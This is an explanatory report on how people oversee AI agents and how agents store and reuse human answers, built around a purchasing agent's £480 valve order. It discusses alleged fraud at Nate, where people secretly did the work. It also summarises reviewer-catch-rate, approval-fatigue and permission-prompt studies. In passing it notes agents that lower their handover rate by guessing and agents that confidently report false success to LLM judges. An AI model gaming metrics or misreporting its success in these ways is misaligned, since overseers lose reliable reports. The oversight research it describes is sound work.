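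If the agent wrongly keeps some of the hard questions, the formula makes it look more efficient. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are hard, but the agent hands over only 40 and answers the other 10 incorrectly. The operator's work falls from 250 minutes to 200, and c rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Under this formula, an agent that never asked for help would need no operator, however many questions it got wrong.

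The hard questions could also take longer than before. Kraus and colleagues point out that operators lose the easy questions they could answer almost automatically, and have to make an effort with every case. They leave open whether this makes the job more interesting or more tiring. If half of the 100 questions are hard and each now takes six minutes instead of five, perhaps because the operator first has to work out what the agent did, those 50 take 300 minutes. All 100 took that long before, so c falls from 1.2 to 1 and the gain is lost.

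### When the provider hides the people

In the cases so far, the people who took over a step worked for the buyer or the help desk, and everyone knew they were involved. A provider can also have its own staff do the agent's work out of the user's sight. Facebook used staff to complete many requests to M, an assistant it tested between 2015 and 2018, and disclosed that people were involved. US authorities allege that the shopping app Nate concealed its use of human workers.

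The shopping app Nate was supposed to work almost exactly like the purchasing agent in the £480 order. A customer would choose a product on any shop's website and press "buy", and the app would fill in the checkout pages and pay. The US securities regulator alleges in a civil complaint (SEC, 2025) that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed nearly all of the orders by hand, while the founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI placed them. Saniger raised more than $42 million from investors.

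According to the complaint, an investor asked in February 2020 about Nate's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. His answer covered "the automation piece only" and excluded problems such as failed cards and products out of stock. The SEC alleges the answer was false because people were completing virtually every order at the time. In June 2021 an employee told him the automation rate was "essentially zero".

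A trial purchase would not have revealed this. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that staff had a list of potential investors whose orders they were to complete promptly. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced parallel criminal charges in April 2025. Its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, adds that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret.

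The criminal charges against Saniger are one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that he was free on a $250,000 bond and that the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The firm considers this the first case over a company's claims about its AI to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

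### Why providers should publish the handover rate

The investor was asking for the handover rate, the share of tasks in which a person does or decides at least one step. Without it, a success rate doesn't show how much of the work people did. Suppose two products each complete 95% of 1,000 orders correctly, but one hands over 50 orders and the other hands over 600. If a person spends five minutes on each of those orders, the first product needs about four hours of human work and the second needs 50 hours.

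Buyers also need the rate to judge how a service will cope with a busy period. A service that depends on people needs more trained staff to handle twice as many orders, while software can often use more computers. Prosecutors say that Saniger had his engineers build simple bots for some of Nate's purchases in autumn 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached. The rate also matters for privacy, because whoever completes a checkout by hand may see the customer's address, purchases and payment details.

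A provider can make its handover rate look lower by counting steps instead of whole tasks. If each 20-step order includes one handover, the rate is 5% of steps but 100% of orders. Providers should therefore publish the share of tasks that include a handover and the average minutes of human work per task. They should publish the task success rate alongside these figures, since an agent can lower its handover rate by guessing.

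The count of handovers also has to include those to the provider's own staff. A purchasing firm can record every question its finance officer receives, but it can't see a contractor in another country typing the firm's address into the supplier's form. If the provider counts only the handovers its customers see, a service like the one the SEC describes could report a handover rate of zero.

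## Do people improve the result and catch the agent's mistakes?

People clearly help an agent when they give it something it lacks, such as a fact or a better plan, but they are much less reliable at spotting mistakes in work that looks finished. The finance officer's reply of "4410" gives the agent a fact it needs. Approving the £480 payment also requires the officer to notice if something is wrong, and a firm can't assume this will happen just because the officer's answers are useful.

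### How much a helpful user adds

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much help improves an agent's results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that often require browsing, reading files and running code. Their prototype, Magentic-UI, answered 30.3% correctly alone, while people score about 92% on GAIA. The researchers then had language models play the user. The score rose to 42.6% when the model playing the user was stronger than the agent's own, and to 51.9% when it was no stronger but had a person's written plan for solving each task.

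The agent asked the stronger model for help in only seven tasks (4.3%) and the informed one in 10%. The stronger model added 20 correct answers, so at least 13 of them must have come from something other than these requests. Both simulated users also commented on the agent's plan before it started, and supplied an answer themselves if the agent finished without one. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from each other or from chance, but commenting on the plan may have helped more than answering questions.

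The results probably make the agent look better than it is. The informed user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, or about 29, and the total score rose by 35. It also revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks where the agent gave its own. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current agent would make fewer mistakes for a helper to fix.

Mozannar and colleagues consider the gains a lower bound, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But a simulated user replies at once and reads everything, which a busy finance officer won't always do.

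*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which working with users, both real and simulated, improved agents' results, although communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users. The paper's own experiments examine a harder task, noticing an agent's mistakes when it hasn't asked for help.

### Reviewing a web agent's work

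Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, which appears to use the same sessions as the Magentic-UI user study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Person and agent together failed one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a basket, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

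The mistakes were small. The participant whose pizza order failed had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed the log, but the basket held two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right total. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

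Magentic-UI's record of its actions was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written summary that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
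|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

For the final study, the researchers added the specification to the full record, linked the two, and compared this new display with Magentic-UI's usual one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

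The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the usual display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of 41 seconds gives g = −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means participants were faster with the new display.

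Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the usual one. The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers, since participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Their average confidence in those 11 mistakes also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). With only 12 people, all these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

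Confidence may have risen because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record showed as met. If the record was wrong, the tick was wrong too. A tick beside "correct valve" on the £480 order would repeat the agent's mistake and make it more convincing.

### Why a plausible process hides a wrong result

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. But reasonable steps are weak evidence that the agent ordered the right version of the valve, because it takes the same steps when it orders the wrong one.

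If 10% of orders are wrong, and nearly all orders, right or wrong, have a reasonable-looking record, then about 10% of the orders with such a record are wrong. To check an order, the officer needs evidence that would look different if the order were wrong, such as the product code.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked step by step how 36 people checked a coding agent's work. Each person wrote six short programs with the agent. In two of the six, the agent's program contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

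In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the work beyond running the supplied tests, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. They tested something specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, and recognised it in 30. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 cases and, in different ways, in two others.

One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault. A charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, if both versions of the valve cost £480, the officer can't detect the wrong one by checking the total, however carefully.

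Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some software developers take the same shortcut in their normal work by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. For a purchase, the equivalent is treating the supplier's confirmation page as proof that the order is correct.

People who knew the subject better fixed more defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A maintenance engineer who has never used an agent may therefore judge the valve better than a finance officer who uses one every day.

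### Does a person make the result better or worse?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues incorrectly summarize this as teams doing worse "than either alone".

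The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

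Combining people and AI led to performance losses in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), as the officer does when deciding whether to approve. Explaining the AI's advice or showing how confident it was made no significant difference on average.

However, in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, whereas a purchasing agent does the work itself and involves the officer at a few points. The review also left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone. An agent that doesn't know the cost centre can't complete the order properly, so the review isn't evidence that answering its question is a waste of time. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and the small gain they found (g = 0.22) could be due to chance.

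People may also get better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can't adapt how they work with an AI if the set-up doesn't help them learn, and that experiments should test this. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the idea. After participants saw how their first three programs did, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and recognised more of the defects. They may also have become used to the tasks.

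### How approval becomes a habit

An officer who reviews orders every day may get worse at it through habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. After 50 harmless requests, clicking "approve" has been the right choice every time, and reading the details has taken time without preventing anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

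Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They aren't necessarily careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they have something more substantial to judge.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

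An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' review would have raised the total only to 943, because they refused just six commands that the check would have allowed. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with that check. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and someone spending their own firm's money might be more careful. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is very low.

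Reviewing habits can also form over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, and the number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they were not just becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to check this.

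*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request didn't make clear what the action would do to the files.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. If an agent took 50 quick approvals as permission to stop asking, it would be relying on the person's habit of approving rather than on a decision they had made.

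The effect on a firm's costs can be large. In the earlier example of 100 orders for £480 each, 10 of them bad, approvals at £4 each saved more than they cost because the officer missed only two of the bad ones. The table shows what happens if the officer catches fewer.

| Approval policy | Bad orders caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 0% | £4,800 |
| Approve every order | 5% | £4,960 |
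| Approve every order | 13.6% | £4,547 |
| Approve every order | 39% | £3,328 |
| Approve every order | 80% | £1,360 |

The approvals pay for themselves only if the officer catches more than about 8% of the bad orders. The three lower catch rates come from coding studies, so they don't predict how many bad orders a finance officer would catch. But they show that a firm needs to know its own officer's catch rate before relying on approvals.

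### Fewer and better approvals

The simplest improvement is to ask for fewer approvals. With the warning signal from the same example, the officer checks only 20 of the 100 orders, including five of the 10 bad ones. If having fewer orders to check lets the officer catch four of those five, the total cost is £2,960. That is much better than checking all 100 and catching 13.6% of the bad ones, even though five bad orders never reach the officer. The gain depends on the officer paying more attention when there are fewer requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests this happens but doesn't prove it.

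Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study wanted the action guard to stop for payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to reduce interruptions, in which a person approves the whole plan once. This suits people because they seem willing to reject plans. But the plan for the £480 order will look fine even if the agent later picks the wrong valve, so a firm that uses plan approval still needs to check the basket before payment.

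That check should compare the basket with requirements that someone wrote down before the agent started. For example:

| Requirement | Original request | Supplier's basket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | VX-204M | VX-204N | Contradicted |
| Quantity | 1 | 1 | Met |
| Delivery | By Thursday | No date shown | Not found |
| Total | Up to £500 | £480 | Met |

An ordinary program should copy the basket's values from the supplier's page, because the agent's report may contain the mistake the check is meant to find. Zhu and Cai similarly argue for comparing what happened with what the user wanted, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. The program can also compare the two codes, since a tired person may miss a one-letter difference. If the codes don't match, the order shouldn't reach the officer as a routine approval.

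"Not found" needs its own label because it is easy to mistake for "met". Participants in the studies of displays wanted to know when the agent had failed to find something and why. They also valued seeing the agent's assumptions, such as the aquarium agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington state. For the valve, the request might state that the agent assumed the firm wanted the manual version. If the officer doesn't know whether that is correct, they can forward the request to maintenance.

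Four participants wanted to be able to change what the agent proposed, as well as accept or refuse it. An officer who is happy with the valve but not with £25 for express delivery could then change the delivery and keep the rest of the order.

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

A firm can measure how often its officer catches mistakes by planting some. Now and then, the controller sends the officer a realistic request with a known mistake, such as the wrong product code or delivery address. The controller records whether the officer notices, then tells the officer what the mistake was. It never places the order, whatever the officer replies. The firm should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, without saying when.

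Unless the firm plants errors in some requests, it can't tell a careful officer from one who approves everything. If the agent makes a mistake in one order out of 50, someone who approves every request without reading it will still be right 98% of the time.

The tests may also help keep the officer alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous program had failed visibly. When a correct program came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people faced that sequence, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that planted errors should continue throughout the year, not only during training.

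Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. A small firm may not have enough people to rotate, but it can recheck a few approved orders each month.

The firm needs a fair number of tests before it relies on the result. If the officer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. At one test for every 20 real orders, those 20 tests would take 400 real orders to complete.

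The errors should also resemble those the agent makes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. An officer who stops an order for £48,000 worth of valves may still approve one with a single wrong letter in its code.

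## How does a person's answer become something the agent knows?

A person's answer becomes something the agent knows when the controller saves it and gives it back to the model on a later task. The model usually doesn't change. Once the finance officer replies "4410", the model can finish that order, but it will have to ask again next time unless the controller saved the reply.

The controller processes a person's answer in five stages. It captures the reply and its context, rewrites them as a statement that will make sense later, indexes the statement, retrieves it when a similar task comes up, and applies it to that task.

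### From "4410" to a stored answer

An answer such as "4410" is only a number unless the controller saves its context. The controller has to record the question, the task, the supplier, the item, the date and the name of the person who answered, because it can't determine in advance which of these the answer depends on. For example, a cost centre may depend on the machine, and a delivery instruction on the supplier.

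People give the agent some useful information by correcting it. If the agent proposes 4100 and the officer replies "no, 4410", the officer is only trying to fix this order, but the correction could also help with the next one. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that learns from such corrections and from direct requests to change a stored memory. The system leaves out corrections that matter only to the current task.

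The controller also has to avoid storing things that nobody told it. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, instructs a model that picks out what to remember not to store the assistant's guesses. If a user asks whether their shoe is broken, the model also must not record that it is. Likewise, if the officer asks "Isn't that the maintenance budget?", the controller shouldn't record that it is.

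The rewriting stage determines how widely the answer will apply. "Cost centre: 4410" is too broad because it would also apply to office chairs. "Order 1187 used 4410" is too narrow because no later order will have that number. A better version is "Charge replacement parts for the packing machine to cost centre 4410". It should include a recheck date, because *Experience Rot* (2026) found that out-of-date experience can make agents fail.

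If a language model does the rewriting, it has to infer the scope from one short reply. The firm can avoid this by asking the officer, in the same message, whether the answer applies to this order, all parts for this machine or everything from this supplier. That adds a few seconds to a reply the officer is already writing.

Some answers aren't worth keeping. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) gives an agent four options for something it has learned from a user. The agent should keep a lasting preference, such as always using dark mode. It should use an instruction only once if the instruction covers a single piece of work, such as the reference style for one report. It should check anything that may have changed, such as a restaurant's opening hours, and ask the user about anything unclear, such as "make it like last time".

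Li and colleagues tested models on 70 such cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in 62.9% of them when its instructions only defined the four options, and in 85.7% when they also contained five rules for choosing. A firm should therefore write out its own rules instead of leaving the choice to the model.

The models were worse at recognising when to ask than when to check. With definitions alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 16 of the 18 cases that needed a check but only 6 of the 12 that needed a question, though with so few cases this could be chance. Its overall score fell from 81.4% to 52.9% when it had to call a tool instead of naming the option, but the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The models had the later task in every case, which a controller that decides as soon as the reply arrives would not have.

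To find an answer again, the controller needs an index. Many systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from text or pictures. Items with similar meanings get similar lists, so the controller compares the new task's list with the stored ones and retrieves the answer whose list is closest.

The agent in *SE-GA* (2026) operates screens, and it looks for past tasks that resemble the new one in both the instruction and the screenshot:

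score = λ × (similarity of instructions) + (1 − λ) × (similarity of screens)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose a purchasing controller used this score for stored answers and retrieved anything above 0.6. The supplier's checkout page looks the same for every order, so the screen similarity is 1.0. An instruction to buy another valve might have a similarity of 0.9 to the original instruction, and an instruction to buy office chairs 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.95 and 0.65, so the controller retrieves the valve's cost centre for the chairs as well. With λ at 0.9, the scores are 0.91 and 0.37, so it retrieves the cost centre only for the valve.

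Embedding similarity is a poor way to match product codes. VX-204M and VX-204N may have almost identical embeddings, although only one fits the machine. The controller should first filter by exact values, such as the supplier, the machine and the product code, and use similarity only for text that people word differently, such as the question.

To apply the answer, the controller can type the value into the form or add the stored statement to the model's instructions. Typing it directly avoids copying errors. If the statement is in the instructions, the model can detect that a rule about machine parts doesn't suit an order for chairs, though it may fail to. In both cases the log should record which stored answer the agent used, so that someone who finds a wrong code can trace its source.

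### Facts, procedures, preferences and permissions

Stored answers fall into four kinds, which differ in how the firm can check that they still hold.

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Parts for the packing machine belong to cost centre 4410 | Look it up in the firm's accounts |
| Procedure | Search this supplier's site by product code | Try it and see whether it works |
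| Preference | Choose the cheapest delivery that arrives in time | Ask the person whose preference it is |
| Permission | "Yes, pay it" | Ask someone with authority to approve the payment |

The officer's answer, "Cost centre 4410", states a fact. The officer may have mistyped it, or the firm may have changed its codes since, but it can be checked against the accounts without asking the officer. The agent can reuse the answer as long as it remains true and applies to the order.

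"Yes, pay it" is a permission, so it is neither true nor false. It allowed one payment of £480 to one supplier and ended when the agent paid. The firm should keep the reply as a record of who approved the payment, but not in the store that the agent searches for answers. Otherwise, a similarity search could return this "yes" next month when the agent is checking whether to pay another £480.

An officer can also give a standing permission, for instance to pay a particular supplier up to £500 per order for parts until 31 March. The controller should enforce these limits; a note in the model's instructions isn't enough.

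One reply can contain more than one kind of answer. "Yes, and charge all our valves to 4410 from now on" gives permission for one payment and states a fact about every later valve, so the controller has to store the two parts separately. "Always use next-day delivery" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a preference but also commits the firm to spending another £25 on each order. The controller should ask the officer whether they meant to approve that cost.

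*DyadMem* sorts memories into six types, including facts about things outside the user, a profile of the user, methods for similar tasks, and things the user has told the agent always or never to do. The first three of these four correspond roughly to facts, preferences and procedures. The fourth could include a standing permission, but none of the six types is specifically for approvals with an amount and an end date. An agent that buys things needs a separate type for these approvals, because treating an old one as a preference could cost the firm money.

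### Four ways to store an answer

A system can store what it has learned as question-answer pairs, saved plans, written rules or changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

| Form | Can people inspect it? | Can the firm limit its scope? | Can the firm withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pair | Yes, by reading one entry | Yes, with fields for supplier, item and dates | Yes, by deleting the entry |
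| Saved plan | Yes, though a code may be buried in a long step | Partly, through the task it is for | Yes, by editing or deleting the plan |
| Written rule in the model's instructions | Yes | Only through its wording, which the model may misapply | Yes, unless another rule repeats it |
| Change to the weights | No, only by testing the model | Not reliably | Only by restoring an earlier version or retraining |

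The agent should store the cost centre as a question-answer pair, since the firm may need to correct it quickly. A saved plan suits a procedure, and a written rule suits a general preference. Training the weights could help an agent get better at using date pickers on many websites, but it's a bad way to store a code that the finance department may change in April.

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype, can save plans for reuse. After a task, the user can have a language model write a plan from the full record, including the user's own messages. The plan goes into a gallery, where the user can read, edit or rerun it. Mozannar and colleagues designed this for repeated jobs such as booking a shuttle to work.

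The user can also attach a saved plan to a new request. For example, a plan for a report on recent papers about agents can guide a report on another subject. As the user types, the system suggests plans that might be relevant. If the user switches on automatic retrieval, the system describes the new task in general terms, searches for saved plans on similar topics, and uses a language model to discard any that aren't relevant. It then gives the Orchestrator, which writes the new plan, at most one of these as a hint.

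This design has a weakness when a task depends on a person's answer. If the officer replied "4410" during the original order, the model might write "enter cost centre 4410" into the saved plan. Anyone who later attaches the plan to an order for chairs has to spot the code and change it. It's safer to put the step "look up the cost centre for this item" in the plan and keep the code in a separate entry. The firm can then change the code in one place instead of searching through every plan.

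*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores written rules, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. For a new task, the system finds the most relevant rules and adds them to the model's instructions. People can read these rules, but a rule such as "check every page of results before choosing" doesn't specify exactly when it applies, so the model has to judge.

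Some systems combine readable and unreadable storage. *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each successful run as a short written strategy, a few tags and eight embeddings that a person can't read. The researchers trained about 1.2% of the model's parameters so that it could use the embeddings. A firm could delete a run's embeddings without retraining the model, but it couldn't read them to check whether they contained an old cost centre.

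This system compares each new run with similar ones, then adds it, merges it with an existing entry or replaces that entry. On Google Maps tasks, 52% of successful runs updated an existing strategy instead of creating a new entry. This keeps the store small but makes it harder to withdraw a run. If one of the merged runs turns out to be wrong, deleting the entry also loses what the system learned from the others, so a firm should keep the original runs.

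### How a help desk learned from its operator

Oshrat and colleagues used a queueing model to estimate how many clients one operator can serve. They also tested how quickly an agent can learn from that operator's answers. They recruited 41 people to play a computer-building game with 107 set steps. Participants could ask for help by text, and an experimenter played the operator.

The agent started with no answers. When a participant asked a question, the agent looked for a similar one in its database. If the participant confirmed the match, the agent gave the stored answer. Otherwise it passed the question to the operator and added the operator's answer to the database. By the 30th session, the agent was handling about half of the questions. The paper's introduction claims 70%, but the live experiment didn't reach that figure.

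The participants' replies also improved the index, which gained another wording of a question each time someone confirmed a match. For example, "The PC is not turning on" and "the pc dont go on" ended up in one group, with a single answer telling the player to press the power button on the front.

After the experiment, the researchers tested whether a language model could match the collected questions to the right groups. The model got 81% of all its decisions right (accuracy), and 74% of the matches it proposed were correct (precision), so about 26 of every 100 proposed matches were wrong. The 74% may be an average over the groups, which would make that count approximate.

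A wrong match did little harm at this help desk, because the participant could reject it. A purchasing agent that fills in forms on its own doesn't have this check. At 74% precision, if it reuses a stored answer on each of 100 forms, it enters 26 wrong values, and the supplier's site will probably accept them all.

Whether 74% is good enough depends on the cost of an error. Using the earlier figures for the officer's time and mistakes, the agent should go ahead without asking if its chance of being right is above about 58% when an error costs £10, or about 97% when it costs £480. A match with 74% precision is therefore good enough for a form error that costs £10 to correct, provided someone corrects it before the agent repeats it, but it is well below the threshold for choosing the valve.

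The firm can also restore the check by adding a line to the payment request, such as "Cost centre 4410, from your answer of 3 March", which the officer can correct before approving. Reading this line takes much less time than answering a new question, but an officer who approves requests out of habit may miss a wrong code.

Answers were also unusually easy to reuse in the game, because every participant did the same steps in the same order and the power button was always in the same place. A firm's questions vary more, and the right answer may depend on the item, the budget or the month. The experiment shows that answers can accumulate quickly when the same questions keep coming up, but a purchasing agent may take longer to reach half.

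### Evorus, an assistant that reused people's answers

In 2017, Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) at Carnegie Mellon University tried a similar approach with a much wider range of questions. They built *Evorus*, a chat assistant run by online workers hired for a few minutes at a time. The workers proposed replies and voted for the best. Software gradually took over some of the proposing and voting.

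One of the programs reused old answers. It started with 3,814 user messages from an earlier assistant, each paired with replies that workers had accepted and nobody had voted against. To find messages similar to a new one, it represented each word as a list of 200 numbers and averaged the lists across the message. This method ignores word order, so "buy the valve, not the pump" and "buy the pump, not the valve" would get the same average. The program then picked one of the two closest matches at random and proposed its reply.

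Eighty people had 281 conversations with Evorus over more than five months. In the first phase, 12.44% of the replies that workers chose were automated. Human votes per reply were 13.81% lower than in a later period without automation, and the average cost of a reply was about a third lower, at $0.142 instead of $0.211. The two periods had different conversations, so automation may not explain all of the saving.

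Workers accepted 30.99% of the reused answers in that phase, compared with 72.04% of the replies that people wrote. The program with the highest acceptance rate, 41.67%, picked a stock phrase at random, such as "Can you provide some more details?" Acceptance therefore measured whether a reply was tolerable rather than useful. In a later phase, where an automated reply needed two votes instead of one, the program that reused old answers had the highest acceptance rate of the four original chat programs.

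Huang and colleagues also worked out when the software could safely vote for a worker's reply. Workers earned points that became bonus pay. A correct automatic vote saved 600 points, and a wrong one cost about 889 on average, so automatic voting saved money if more than about 60% of the votes were right. They chose a stricter setting, at which about 82% were right in tests. In the first phase, the automatic vote still needed at least one human vote alongside it.

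In that phase, outside raters scored conversations with automated replies slightly higher for satisfaction (3.57 out of 5, against 3.47) but lower for clarity (3.74 against 4.04). Today's models would match questions far better than word averages did. But Evorus saved money while people were still checking nearly everything, so its results don't show that old answers are safe to reuse without a check.

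### What agents gain from their own past runs

More recent research mostly stores records of the agent's own work instead of people's answers. In an early example, *Agent S*, Agashe, Han and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two stores. One holds summaries of whole tasks, including failures, and helps the agent plan. The other holds detailed steps for parts of tasks that the agent judged it had completed, and helps it carry out such parts. The agent filled both stores by practising on made-up tasks before starting real work.

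On the original OSWorld tests, the success rate rose from 11.21% to 20.58%. The gain came from the whole system, which also searched the web and used a new way of operating the screen. Newer agents do far better, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Ouyang and colleagues isolated the effect of memory better by running the same models with different kinds of memory on WebArena's website tasks. In the table, "past runs" are full records of earlier work, and "workflows" are routines taken from successful runs.

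| Model | No memory | Past runs | Workflows | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The written rules added 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, and the agents needed fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average fell from 9.7 to 8.3. One likely reason is that full records contain a lot of irrelevant detail, while the rules also include lessons from failures.

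The system used a language model to judge whether a run had succeeded, without giving it the right answer. Such judges often mark a failed run as successful when the agent confidently reports success, so the system could store a bad method as a good one. A person's answer can give the agent information it couldn't have found by itself, but these tests don't measure the value of that information.

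The gains also depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues tried their hybrid memory on three small models. It raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 12.5% to 35.0% and that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 17.1% to 31.2%. Text memories lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's rate to 11.2% with written rules and 8.6% with workflows.

Storing more runs helped only up to a point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 19.5% of Amazon tasks with 500 runs in memory, and 63.4% with either 2,000 or 8,000. A firm with ten successful orders a week would take nearly four years to collect 2,000 runs, though it may need far fewer if it keeps buying from the same supplier.

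Testing lessons before storing them can keep out bad ones. The system in *Live-Evo* (2026) writes a possible lesson after a poor result, retries the task with it, and stores the lesson only if the result improves by a statistically significant amount. It also gives less weight to stored lessons that later make results worse. A purchasing firm can't repeat a real order without buying a second valve, but it could test a lesson on a copy of the site or stop each test just before payment.

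Capable agents may not need most of this advice. In *REM* (2026), the same stored experience helped coding agents of middling ability but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several percentage points, although each result comes from a single set of runs. General tips on using websites may therefore become less useful as models improve, but the firm will still need the officer's answer because a better model still can't work out which budget pays for the packing machine.

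## What can go wrong when stored answers are reused?

A wrong stored answer causes the same error every time the agent uses it. Suppose a firm has 100 stored answers, three of which are wrong, and the agent uses each answer 40 times. The agent will make 120 wrong entries on suppliers' forms.

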